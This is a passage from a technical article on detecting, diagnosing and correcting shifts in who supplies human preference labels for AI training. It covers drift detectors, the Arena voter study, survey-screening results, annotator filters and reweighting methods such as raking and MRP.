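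The classifier is far from perfect even when the influx is dramatic. If women's share rises from 50% to 75% and no other trait changes, the classifier does best by guessing "this week" for every woman and "last month" for every man. That is right for 75% of the new group and 50% of the old, or 62.5% overall. If the share rises only to 53%, the best possible accuracy is 51.5%, and the operator would need more than 4,000 people in the test to distinguish that from luck. The cumulative-sum chart is better at detecting small changes in a trait the operator already tracks.

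After an alarm, the operator can also list the people the classifier most confidently assigned to this week and see what they have in common. Rabanser and colleagues found such examples helpful for describing a shift.

Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, warns against giving the classifier any field that only increases with time, because it separates any two periods even when nothing else has changed. Account numbers and join dates are examples. The names of newly released models would cause the same problem on a voting site.

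### Reference comparisons that never change

Newcomers can match earlier participants on every logged trait and still prefer different answers. To detect this, an operator can mix fixed reference items into the ordinary tasks, asking many people over time to judge the same two answers to the same prompt.

In the earlier example, a video moved support for the longer answer from 45% to 52.5%. If a project collects 2,000 labels a day and reserves 5% of its tasks for reference items, it gets 100 reference judgments a day. A cumulative-sum chart of the share of these judgments favoring the longer answer would typically detect the shift in five or six days.

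Items on which people are nearly unanimous are good for catching careless clicking. If one participant in five starts to click at random, a 95% majority falls to 86%, while a 55% majority falls only to 54%. Items that divide opinion leave more room for a change in taste to show. Each person should see each item only once, and the items should stay unpublished.

Developers already run similar checks on quality. For the dataset behind *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 9.4% of the tasks in the annotators' training phase were attention tests. The team assessed quality for each annotator and for groups of 500 from one country and language. A group-level check could reveal an influx of careless annotators that individual checks would miss, but attention tests have right answers, so they are little help in detecting a change in preferences.

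Reference items are harder to use on voting sites because visitors write their own prompts. The nearest equivalent on Arena is a pair of models whose versions never change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* identified fourteen such pairs that voters judged often in both 2023 and 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in every pair, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. But when voters picked a winner, they chose the stronger model about as often in August 2024 as in January. Tracking "both are bad" votes would therefore have raised an alarm that tracking winners would not. It would have been a false alarm if taken as a sign of an influx, because the share rose gradually over many months. For detecting an influx, reference items that ask people to choose between two answers seem safer than items that ask whether an answer is good enough.

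Another option is to show the same annotator an item twice without saying so. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators judged whether turns of phrase in research papers were annoying, and each unknowingly saw 80 items again. McNemar's test, which compares how many labels changed in each direction, found no drift, but it had little chance of finding any. For one annotator, only two labels had changed to or from "annoying", and with two changes the smallest possible p-value is 0.5. This method needs far more repeats, and it doesn't help with people who have just arrived because it tracks existing annotators.

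### How well shift detectors perform

Rabanser and colleagues tested detectors on image datasets in which they had altered some of the images. The classifier test detected 21% of the shifts with 100 new images, 51% with 1,000 and 67% with 10,000. The best method, which compared an existing image classifier's outputs on old and new images, detected 47%, 70% and 79% at the same sample sizes. With 1,000 images, it detected 72% of the shifts that affected half the images, but only 54% of those that affected a tenth. An influx that supplies a tenth of the labels may be similarly hard to detect.

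In those tests, the detectors correctly flagged a difference between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, apparently because the sixes in one set lean slightly to the right. The difference did not make the model that read the digits less accurate.

More recent tests use data that arrive in sequence and change at a known point. Many of the detectors monitor a predictive model's errors and raise an alarm when the errors increase. Oda compared several detectors on artificial streams of 20,000 observations.

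| Detector | What it watches | Runs with false alarms | Missed changes | Delay, in observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | Errors | 18% | 60% on one type of stream | 56–5,320 |
| DDM | Errors | 65% | 5% | 21–660 |
| Page–Hinkley, a relative of the cumulative-sum chart | Errors | 13% | 5% | 90–690 |
| D3, a classifier test | Inputs only | 0% | Every change in how inputs map to labels | 1,000 |
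| Oda's own monitor | Inputs and labels | 0% | 0% | 500–1,650 |

At 200 labels a day, Oda's monitor would take three to nine days to detect an influx. It raised no false alarms in 40 runs, but that is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%, and Oda designed both the monitor and the test. The D3 result is more informative because it follows from the method's inputs. A classifier that uses only data about who took part can't detect that similar people now judge differently.

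Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, found the same weakness on seven real datasets. A detector that monitored only the inputs ranked first on every dataset when the researchers abruptly scrambled the inputs, but close to last when they swapped labels. Most detectors also did worse when a change was gradual.

Published detection delays are a poor guide to how a detector will perform elsewhere. In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) ran detectors on the errors that three predictive models made on one gradually changing data stream. DDM's average interval between false alarms was 1,408 observations with one model and 238,456 with another. A cumulative-sum detector took an average of 841 to 2,858 observations to detect a change and missed 30% to 60% of changes.

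For preference labels, the predictive model would be a reward model, and the error would be its failure to predict people's choices. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) corrupted growing shares of the training labels and found that the reward signal halved only once between a sixth and a third of them were wrong. The standard accuracy score barely moved, so a developer who retrained the reward model each month and checked only that score could miss a large change.

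Testing the checks on the operator's own data is a better guide. Cerqueira and colleagues shuffle real records to remove any existing trend, introduce an artificial change at a random point, and repeat this 50 times for each setting. An operator could do the same with labels from a quiet period, adding extra copies of labels from people under 30 after a random date and measuring how long each check takes to respond. Shuffling also removes weekend effects and other regular patterns, so the test will understate false alarms unless the operator also runs the checks on the unshuffled data.

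### How detection fails

A moving baseline can hide slow growth. Suppose women's share of the labels rises from 50% by one point a week, and the operator compares each week with the previous four. The gap is always 2.5 points, so the stability index stays near 0.003, far below 0.1, even after 25 weeks, when women supply 75% of the labels. Against a fixed baseline, the index would pass 0.1 after about 16 weeks. A cumulative-sum chart with a fixed baseline and 200 submissions a day would signal the change after about four weeks, when the share was 54%. The length of the comparison period also matters. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) notes that short windows suit sudden changes but may miss gradual ones.

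Running many checks raises the risk of a false alarm. An operator who tests ten unrelated traits every day at the 5% level has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm on a day with no influx, and is almost certain to get one within a week. The usual remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. Rabanser and colleagues were surprised to find that separate tests with this strict correction did about as well as a single test of all the variables together.

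Cumulative-sum charts also give more false alarms as more traits are monitored. Ten traits, each with one chart for rises and another for falls, would give a false alarm about every 47 days. Raising the threshold from 5 to 8 restores the original interval of about two and a half years, but detecting the jump to 60% women then takes four days instead of three, and detecting the drift to 53% takes 23 days instead of 15. In simulations for *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (2026), the false-alarm rate of a detector with a fixed threshold also grew steadily the longer it ran, while a threshold that rose over time kept the rate near zero.

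A surge in volume can set off an alarm even if the mix of people stays the same. Suppose the true share of women has always been 51%, and the operator rounded the baseline to 50%. At 200 submissions a day, the error is too small to build up on the chart. At 2,000 a day, the same one-point error is 0.9 standard deviations, and the alarm goes off in about two weeks. The operator can avoid this by setting a minimum change worth acting on, such as two points. An alarm based on traffic alone is worse, because it would go off on every busy day, even when the mix of people hasn't changed.

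The hardest change to guard against is one in a trait that nobody logged. People who came to Arena because they admired nano-banana's pictures may have had the same ages, countries and languages as everyone else. In that case the first three checks would show no change, and only reference items could reveal the difference. Even then, the result would be easy to misread. If an operator has not recorded age, a composition effect from an influx of young people would look like participants changing their minds.

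## Finding out what caused the change

An alarm shows that something about the labels has changed, but not why. The mix of people supplying them may have changed, the same people may be judging differently, the prompts may be different, or some answers may be insincere. Each cause has its own test and needs a different remedy.

| Cause | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| New mix of people | Split the change by group and by join date | Each group answers as before, but the groups' shares have moved |
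| Same people judging differently | Follow people who took part both before and after | Their own verdicts on unchanged items have moved |
| Different prompts | Have people judge old and new prompts side by side | The change appears only on the new prompts |
| Insincere answers | Trap questions, repeated items and a check for favouring one side of the screen | Newcomers fail more often than established participants |

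An influx can set off several of these causes at once, so the practical question is usually how much each one contributed.

### Splitting the change in two

Demographers face a similar problem with death rates. A town can have a high death rate because its people are old, or because people of every age die sooner than elsewhere. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to divide the difference between two rates into these two parts. For preference labels, the calculation is

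composition = Σ (new share − old share) × average of the group's old and new support

changed answers = Σ (new support − old support) × average of the group's old and new share

where Σ means adding up the results for all groups.

In the running example, a video raises the share of labels from people under 30 from 50% to 75%. If support for the longer answer also rises by two percentage points in both age groups, overall support goes from 45% to 54.5%.

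| | Under 30 | Over 30 | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of labels | 50% → 75% | 50% → 25% | |
| Support for the longer answer | 60% → 62% | 30% → 32% | 45% → 54.5% |
| Composition | 0.25 × 61 = 15.25 | −0.25 × 31 = −7.75 | 7.5 points |
| Changed answers | 2 × 0.625 = 1.25 | 2 × 0.375 = 0.75 | 2 points |

Of the 9.5-point rise, 7.5 points are a composition effect and 2 points come from changed answers.

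The averages matter when the groups change by different amounts. If support rises by four points among people under 30 and does not change among everyone else, total support reaches 55.5%. The composition part is then 7.5 points if the operator uses the old levels of support and 8.5 points with the new ones. Kitagawa's formula gives 8 points, which leaves 2.5 points for changed answers.

Small changes in answers are hard to measure this way. With 2,000 labels in each period, one per person, the two-point figure has a margin of error of about three points, so it could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 labels in each period, the margin falls to about 1.4 points.

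A more serious problem is that "changed answers" can appear when nobody has changed an answer. Suppose the established participants judge as before, while the newcomers, all under 30, choose the longer answer 64% of the time instead of the 60% usual for their age. If newcomers supply half the labels, the total is again 54.5%. Splitting by age would attribute 7.8 points to composition and 1.7 to changed answers, because the formula treats all young people as one group.

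Splitting the labels by join date avoids this mistake. The total change equals the change among established participants plus the newcomers' share of the labels times the gap between newcomers and established participants. In the second version, this is 0 + 0.5 × (64 − 45) = 9.5 points, all due to the newcomers. In the first version, where everyone's support rose by two points, it is 2 + 0.5 × (62 − 47), which again gives 2 points from the rise in support and 7.5 from the newcomers. The operator needs only the join date of the person who supplied each label.

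Established participants who are still active may differ from those who have stopped taking part. So to find out whether people have changed how they judge, an operator has to compare each person's verdicts with their own earlier ones.

### Following the same voters on Arena

The largest test of this kind used Arena's public log. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu asked why people so often complain that a chatbot has got worse. The company may have changed the model, or users may now expect more.

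To separate the two, they selected 1,260,967 votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, in which both models had fixed versions. Some of these models were dated releases that the vendor had promised not to alter, and the rest were open models whose files anyone can download. Chen, Zheng and Zhu compared each of the 2,231 pairs of models only with itself at other dates, so the arrival of better models on the site could not affect the result.

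Arena's voters could choose a winner, call a tie, or say that both answers were bad. They chose the last option in an average of 17.1% of these votes, and the share rose steadily.

| Comparison | Rise in "both are bad" votes, points per month | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Same pair of models, whole period | 1.71 | 1,260,967 |
| Same pair of models, 2024 only | 1.91 | 1,155,923 |
| Same voter over time | 1.90 | 365,074 |
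| Same voter judging the same pair, at least a month apart | 2.30 | 11,642 |
| Each voter's first recorded vote, by month of arrival | 1.25 | 344,524 |

The figures for the same voter are at least as large as the overall figure, which is good evidence that individual voters became stricter. If a changing mix of people had caused the whole rise, these figures would be close to zero. However, the evidence comes from the 6% of voters who could be followed for a month or more. These regulars cast 29% of the votes.

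The last row compares arrival cohorts, which are groups of people who first took part in the same period. People who arrived in the summer of 2024 were harsher on an old pair of models from their first vote than people who had arrived a year earlier, so time spent on Arena can't explain the difference. The later arrivals may have used better chatbots elsewhere, as Chen, Zheng and Zhu suggest, or they may have been more demanding people. The log doesn't record people's earlier use of AI, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed.

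They also tested whether a voter becomes harsher immediately after seeing a strong model and found no such effect. Voters' standards seem to have risen slowly.

Choices between two answers were much more stable. Over seven months of 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner had a trend of 0.00 points a month, with a 95% interval of −1.9 to +1.9 points for the total change, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share fell in 2023, at one point by 9.4 points, but there were few votes then and most involved a small set of early models. This is reassuring for a developer who collects only preference labels, but if the developer also asks whether an answer is acceptable, labels from different years don't mean the same thing.

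The share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site barely changed, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024, because the models improved about as fast as the voters' standards rose. An operator watching the whole site would therefore have noticed almost nothing.

#### Changes to the site itself

An operator should rule out changes in its own software before attributing a change in the data to voters. Arena's programmers altered the voting page 56 times during the study. If those alterations had caused the rise, it should have stopped between them, but it continued at 1.03 to 2.61 points a month, depending on how finely Chen, Zheng and Zhu divided the period.

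A company can also run a fixed model with different settings, such as a lower limit on the length of its answers. The log records answer length, so the team looked separately at models whose answers stayed about the same length. The rise among those models was 1.16 points a month, which is smaller than the main figure but far from zero.

#### The jump of 7 August 2024

One event in the log looks very much like an influx. On 7 August 2024, a week before the log ends, daily traffic rose from about 5,808 votes to 7,511. The share of "both are bad" votes on unchanged pairs rose by 8.7 points, the largest jump in the study. But a new top-rated OpenAI model, chatgpt-4o-latest, had first appeared on the site the day before, so the date alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

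A rough calculation suggests that newcomers don't fully explain the change. The extra votes made up about 23% of the new total. If everyone else voted as before, the extra voters must have rejected both answers in more than half of their votes, about 38 percentage points more often than the others did. Ordinary newcomers are unlikely to reject both answers that often. Perhaps many of the extra votes were careless, or many established voters left at the same time and there were far more newcomers than the increase in votes suggests.

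A direct test would measure the jump again using only voters who appeared in the log before 7 August. Chen, Zheng and Zhu don't report one, but they do show that their main result holds when that week is excluded. The overall rise is then 1.56 points a month instead of 1.71, and the rise by month of arrival is 1.17 instead of 1.25.

#### Voters identified by network address

Arena's log identifies voters by network address, and many people in an office, at a university or on a mobile network can share one address. Some of the within-voter comparisons may therefore be between two different people, and a figure that is supposed to exclude changes in the mix of people could partly reflect them.

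The opposite error affects first votes. When someone who normally votes at home votes from a phone, they get a second IP address and count as a newcomer. This makes newcomers look more like established voters than they are.

Neither error is likely to overturn the main result, since a shared address would have to attract harsher people month after month. But studying a change that happens within a few days, such as an influx, requires a more reliable way to tell new voters from established ones. The accounts Arena has since introduced would help.

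#### Removing a shift that all models share

Suppose an operator has found that verdicts drifted but still wants to compare this month's with last year's. Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested a correction on the 18 unchanged models that had at least 10,000 votes over at least four months:

1. Set aside all votes that involve the model in question.
2. Use the remaining pairs to estimate how much harsher voters were in each month.
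3. Subtract that month's figure from the verdicts on the model.
4. Check whether any trend remains.

Before the correction, "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.40 points a month on these models' pairs, and the rise was statistically significant for 17 of the 18. An operator who tracked each model separately would have concluded that nearly all of them had gotten worse. After the correction, the average rise was 0.19 points.

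The method works the same way whatever the cause, which makes it useful but also means it can't identify the cause. If an influx of impatient newcomers had raised rejections equally for every model, the correction would have removed that increase too. It would not remove the effect of newcomers who favour one model, as nano-banana's admirers may have done, because that effect isn't the same for every model.

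### Checking the prompts

In the earlier example, model A's share of the votes falls from 50% to 44% when newcomers bring more casual conversation. The simplest test is to save prompts and answers from before the influx, mix them with recent ones, and show both sets to established participants and newcomers. If the prompts caused the fall, A will win about 50% of comparisons on the old set and 44% on the new set, whoever is judging. If the change in judges caused it, the two groups will vote differently on the same prompts and answers. About 1,000 labels on each set are usually enough to detect a six-point difference.

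A voting site could ask visitors to judge prompts they did not write, but they may do this less carefully. The alternative is to compare votes on similar prompts. Chen, Zheng and Zhu did this by accounting for each prompt's language, whether it involved code or mathematics, and seven difficulty tags. These adjustments reduced the monthly rise in "both are bad" votes only from 1.71 points to 1.63. On easy English prompts with a single question, the rise was 1.30 points.

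This approach can miss changes in the prompts that nobody recorded. The public log has no prompt text, and the recorded features explain only about 2% of the variation in the votes. By a common rule of thumb, unrecorded features would have to matter 36 times as much as the recorded ones to account for the whole trend. If prompts could in principle explain 10% of the variation, which seems plausible, the figure drops to 2.7 times. Changing prompts are therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise, but they may well explain some of it.

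### Looking for insincere answers

Random clicking pulls every result towards 50%, so an operator can recognise it by looking at many items together. If half the labels are random, 80% support for an answer falls to 65%, while 45% support rises only to 47.5%. A new mix of people raises support on some items and lowers it on others, but barely changes the results on which everybody agrees.

Other careless participants always choose the first answer, which is the one on the left. On a site that shuffles the two answers, sincere judges choose the left one about half the time. If newcomers choose it 58% of the time, at least 16% of their labels must have depended on position rather than content.

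Votes can also be insincere because people have coordinated to push a particular model up or down, so a sudden wave of votes may not be spontaneous.

#### Three ways to screen survey respondents

The best recent test of screening comes from surveys. In a 2023 comparison, Pew found many bogus respondents in samples of people who sign up for surveys online. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) tested three ways of removing them, using responses from 11,114 US adults who took an online opt-in survey in November 2024.

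- **Trap questions.** Respondents were suspect if they claimed to use a made-up social network called Fizzypress, to have received money from an agency that closed in 1920, to have visited the International Space Station, or to have served on a rare type of icebreaker. One "yes" was enough.
- **Automated prescreening.** A commercial system called Sentry asked a few questions before the survey and examined the respondent's device, location and browser.
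- **Voter-file matching.** Respondents gave their name and address, and Pew kept only those it could find in a national database of registered voters.

Since nobody knows which respondents were really bogus, Pew compared the quality of the answers that remained.

| | Respondents removed | "Yes" to 10 or more of 15 questions | Irrelevant or nonsensical written answers | Average pull of the first option |
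|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | none | 7% | 12% | 7 points |
| Trap questions | 18% | 1% | 7% | 3 points |
| Prescreening | 48% | 2% | 5% | 4 points |
| Voter-file matching | 64% | 12% | about 12% | 9 points |

The last column shows how much more often people chose an option when it was listed first than when it was listed last.

Trap questions did about as well as the commercial system while removing far fewer people. Voter-file matching removed nearly two thirds of the sample, and the remaining responses were worse than the original set. Most of the damage came from asking for a name and address. About half the respondents refused, and they were the more honest half, since genuine people had a reason to protect their privacy and people who wanted the payment had a reason to comply. Only 3% of those who refused said "yes" to ten or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed.

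Matching respondents to the voter file did not fix this. Nearly three quarters of those who gave details were found in the file, but 12% of the matched group still said "yes" to almost everything. Mercer points out that the details may have belonged to somebody else. Among respondents who were supposedly under 30, the share who said "yes" to almost everything rose from 10% to 25%.

This risk may also apply to voting sites that respond to an influx by counting only people who prove their identity. Logging in requires people to disclose less than a home address, so the effect should be weaker, but it could be in the same direction.

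Screening out bogus respondents also made the results less accurate on one important question, how people had voted. Before screening, Donald Trump and Kamala Harris were tied at 48%, close to Trump's real lead of about two points. Harris led by three points after screening with trap questions, six after prescreening and seven after matching. The genuine respondents leaned towards Harris, and the bogus ones had hidden this by claiming to have voted for the winner. The names appeared in random order, so they weren't just clicking the first one. In Pew's earlier study, similar respondents had claimed to vote for Joe Biden, who won in 2020. So when screening changes a result, the new result isn't necessarily more accurate.

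An operator investigating an influx should give newcomers and established participants the same trap questions. Some honest people fail these questions too, and the comparison shows whether failures have become more common or were already as common before the influx.

#### Answers written by AI

Participants can also have a chatbot do the work. Estimates of how many do so vary enormously, and most of the variation seems to depend on where the participants come from.

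Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a short survey about drones with 250 US participants in July and August 2025, recording keystrokes and any text that was copied or pasted. They suspected participants of using AI if they copied a question and pasted in an outside answer, pasted something for every written question, or admitted using AI. This test flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. The groups were small, at 50 and 49 people, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8% of participants also came from closely related network addresses, so some may have been working together or may have been the same person.

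Other findings fall between these extremes. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports signs of AI use in up to 45% of submissions to one laboratory's studies. In one submission, the participant wrote about not experiencing confusion "in the same way humans do". Pew classed only 1% of written answers in its 2024 survey as probably AI-written, though it acknowledges it would have missed subtler ones. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study of 13 survey companies. Fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 of the companies contained text that a human probably didn't write, compared with about 16% of 400 responses from the thirteenth. Prolific paid for that study and built the detector, but the result fits Xu and Malkin's. Because suppliers can differ this much, a developer should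 check its own instead of relying on an average.

Researchers also disagree about what the problem is. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish between a person who gets help from a chatbot, a program that completes a survey when someone gives it the link, and a program that has its own account on a survey platform and takes part unaided. They argue that alarming claims about the third rest on evidence about the other two. The distinction is sound, although one of these researchers works for Prolific, another used to advise it, and a journal rejected the piece. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, quotes researchers who consider careless people a bigger problem than bots. Some of their evidence dates from 2018 to 2023, mostly before chatbots were widely available.

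These figures suggest a risk to preference labels but don't measure it, because a label is a click, and Xu and Malkin could not establish whether suspected AI users had also asked the chatbot about the multiple-choice questions. Of those participants, 67.4% answered a simple reading question correctly, compared with 90.9% of the others. A chatbot answers that question easily, so many of them were probably clicking carelessly and using AI only for the writing. If a worker did ask a chatbot which of two answers was better, the labels would be consistent, so checks for random clicking would not reveal that they were wrong.

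The test for pasting also wouldn't work well on a site like Arena, where people have good reasons to paste code and documents into their prompts. Speed isn't a reliable sign of AI use either. Suspected AI users spent a median of ten minutes on the survey and the others spent six, though that difference could be due to chance.

Blocking AI use can make the data worse in another way. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, suspected AI use fell to a little more than a quarter of participants, but 29.4% gave useless answers such as "yes" to an open question. On Prolific, no AI use was detected after participants were politely asked not to use it.

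### Whether a filter removes noise or people

Many projects skip these investigations and discard annotators whose labels look unreliable. This is especially tempting after an influx of newcomers, whose labels often look odd beside the established ones.

A common filter removes people who often disagree with the majority. In the running example, all participants answer carefully, and most labels before the video favour the shorter answer. Older participants agree with that majority 70% of the time and younger ones 40%, so on comparisons like this one the filter removes mainly younger people. After the video, the majority favours the longer answer. Younger participants now agree with it 60% of the time and older ones 30%, so the same filter removes mainly older people, even though they took part before the video and their preferences haven't changed.

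In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested such filters on two datasets in which earlier researchers had already identified the spammers, partly from attention checks. One contains 123 people's safety ratings of chatbot conversations, and the other is a survey of 207 Mechanical Turk workers. The filters were most accurate when they removed only the worst 2% to 4% of annotators. When they removed more than about 5%, the average label moved further from the genuine annotators' average, even though spammers made up 15% of the annotators in one dataset and 19% in the other.

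The reason is that spammers did not behave as the filters assume. Most gave answers much like everyone else's. The few who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, and someone who always picks the most popular answer agrees with the majority quite often, unlike a genuine person with unusual opinions.

#### Inconsistent annotators

Another kind of filter detects people who rate the same thing inconsistently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many labels don't reflect real preferences. In PRISM, they found 44 cases where the same person rated an identical exchange twice, with scores at least 15 points apart. One participant rated the same chatbot reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

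Their best-known result is the one mentioned earlier, that filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. It uses data from Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, who had 100 people on Prolific each rate the same 150 prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100 (as harmful as possible). The filter works in these steps:

1. Group the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm.
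2. Measure how much each person's ratings vary within a theme.
3. Divide this by the variation expected if the same person's ratings were grouped at random.
4. Treat people with high ratios as inconsistent.

Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and recorded the verdict as "harmful" if most of their scores were above 50. They did this with all the annotators, with the more consistent half, and with the less consistent half.

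The 18.6% probably overstates the filter's effect. According to the paper's appendix, 17 prompts changed verdict when only the consistent half of the annotators was used, and 11 when only the inconsistent half was used. Together these are 28 of the 150 prompts, almost exactly the headline figure. Removing the inconsistent half alone would then have changed about 11% of verdicts. The paper also doesn't compare this with removing half the annotators at random. PluriHarms was designed to include many borderline prompts, and some of their verdicts would change whichever half was removed.

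A larger problem is that these people may not have been inconsistent. Li and colleagues wrote their prompts to range from harmless to plainly dangerous, so a careful judge should rate two prompts about the same theme differently. Yet someone who rates every prompt about self-harm at 90 gets an excellent consistency score, while someone who gives 20 to a question about prevention and 95 to a request for methods gets a poor one.

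This may help explain why inconsistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than consistent ones. The correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that noise makes labels more permissive, but it could equally mean that people who judge case by case find fewer prompts harmful. If so, the filter removes a point of view. A check of the remaining annotators' backgrounds would not reveal the loss, because age, education, politics and other traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent.

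The comparison of differently worded prompts is closer to a test of noise, but it also depends on judgment. One person, who was probably not paying attention, gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's controls and 0 to a rewording of it. But across all participants, the first wording scored 15 points higher on average, which suggests that many people saw a real difference.

Showing people the same item twice is the fairest method because it doesn't penalize unusual opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats before judging an individual. That requires at least 190 or so labels per person, and most people who arrive through a video will never give that many. An operator can therefore measure the consistency of newcomers as a group but can't reliably identify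 the careless ones.

A statistical model can also allow for groups that disagree. *NUTMEG* (2025) describes one that estimates a separate correct label for each group, so that a person who differs from the majority but agrees with their own group isn't mistaken for a spammer. In simulations it recovered both groups' labels even when the minority had supplied only a quarter as much data. But several people from each group must label the same item, and the operator must know who belongs to which group. After an influx, an operator with join dates could treat newcomers as a separate group.

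## Reweighting the labels

An operator can keep every label from an influx but limit the newcomers' influence by counting some labels more than others. Survey researchers have long corrected unbalanced samples this way. Weighting can undo a composition effect, but it does not correct careless or false answers. The operator also needs to have recorded at least one trait of the participants that can be compared with the target population.

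### Post-stratification

The simplest method sorts participants into groups and gives every label in a group the same weight:

w = group's share of the target population / group's share of the labels

In the running example, half of the target population is under 30, but people under 30 supply 75% of the labels after the video. Their labels get a weight of 0.50 / 0.75 = 0.67, and everyone else's get 0.50 / 0.25 = 2. Support for the longer answer is then

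0.75 × 0.67 × 60% + 0.25 × 2 × 30% = 30% + 15% = 45%

which was its level before the video.

The price is more random error, because the result now leans heavily on a minority of the labels. A formula from the statistician Leslie Kish gives the effective sample size of weighted data, in the older sense that covers random error but not selection bias:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

Suppose the project had 1,000 labels before the video and has 2,000 after it. The weights add up to 2,000 and their squares to about 2,667, so the effective sample size is 1,500. Weighting loses a quarter of the data's precision, but 1,500 is more than the 1,000 labels the project had before. If the newcomers judge like other people of their age, weighting their labels is therefore better than discarding them.

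The operator must also decide which population to match. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, compared a million AI-generated profiles of Korean adults with official statistics on sex, age and province. The largest possible error in any subgroup's share was 1.8 percentage points when measured against the resident register for April 2026, but 0.6 points against the 2024 census of Korean nationals. For a chatbot, choosing between current users and all adults would probably make a much bigger difference.

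The three traits Song and Hong use produce 204 groups. A project with 2,000 labels would average about ten per group, and some groups would probably have none, which weighting can't correct.

### Raking

Raking avoids tiny groups by matching one trait at a time. Suppose a video has brought in many young women. To reweight their labels, the operator needs to know what share of the target population is under 30 and what share is female (say, 50% each), but not what share is both.

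| | Share of labels | After matching age | After matching gender | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 55% | 36.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Men under 30 | 20% | 13.3% | 20.0% | 21.2% |
| Women over 30 | 15% | 30.0% | 22.5% | 21.2% |
| Men over 30 | 10% | 20.0% | 30.0% | 28.8% |

Matching gender lowers the share of people under 30 to 47.5%, so the operator matches age again, then gender, and repeats until both fit. Here, two rounds bring both within a tenth of a percentage point of their targets. The final weights reduce precision by about a third, according to Kish's formula.

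Raking matches the total for each trait to the target population, but it can leave combinations of traits out of proportion. If age and gender are unrelated in the target population, each of the four groups should make up 25% of the weighted sample, yet young women still make up 28.8%. An operator who knows the population shares for pairs of traits can rake to those as well.

### Propensity weights from a reference sample

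Official statistics cover age and gender, but not some traits that may matter more for AI preferences, such as how often a person uses a chatbot. A reference sample, carefully drawn from the target population, can provide this information. Its members answer the same background questions as the participants but don't have to judge any AI answers.

Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018), in *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, describe the procedure, which for preference labels would be:

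1. Combine the participants and the reference sample in one dataset.
2. Train a model to estimate, from a person's traits, the probability that they came from each source.
3. Divide the probability of the reference sample by the probability of the participant pool. The result is the person's weight.

With 100 people from each source, the running example has 75 participants and 50 reference members under 30. A young person therefore has a 60% chance of being a participant and gets a weight of 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67. An older person gets a weight of 2. These are the same weights as before, so the method is useful mainly when there are many traits. A company that collects feedback inside a product has a good reference in its own records, which show every user's country, account age and level of activity.

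If the weighting model is wrong, the weights will be wrong. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) explains a safeguard called doubly robust post-stratification. The analyst predicts everyone's answers from their traits, then corrects the predictions by the weighted average error among participants. The result is sound if the recorded traits explain who took part and either the prediction model or the weighting model is right.

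Propensity weights can also become extreme. Someone with a 2% chance of being a participant gets a weight of 49. A common remedy is to raise every weight to a power between 0 and 1, which *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes for reward models. Taking square roots in the running example changes the weights from 2 and 0.67 to 1.41 and 0.82. The loss of precision falls from 25% to 7%, but support for the longer answer is 49%, so more than half of the original error remains.

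### Multilevel regression with post-stratification

Multilevel regression with post-stratification, or MRP, can handle thousands of small groups, including empty ones. It has three steps:

1. Divide the target population into cells, each a combination of traits such as "woman, under 30, Brazil".
2. Predict the support in each cell from effects that cells share: support = σ(baseline + age effect + gender effect + country effect + …), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).
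3. Average the predictions, weighting each cell by its population: estimate = Σ(N × prediction) / ΣN, where N is the number of people in the cell.

In the second step, the model also estimates how much groups tend to differ, and pulls the figures for small groups towards the average. Statisticians call this partial pooling. A simpler method that Kim (2026), in *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates*, tests alongside MRP shows the principle. If y of a cell's n labels favour the longer answer, and p is the support expected from other data, the estimate is

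(y + κp) / (n + κ)

where κ sets the strength of the pull. With p at 60% and κ at 20, a cell whose four labels all favour the longer answer gets an estimate of 67% instead of 100%. A cell with 400 labels and 80% support gets 79%, because it has enough data of its own.

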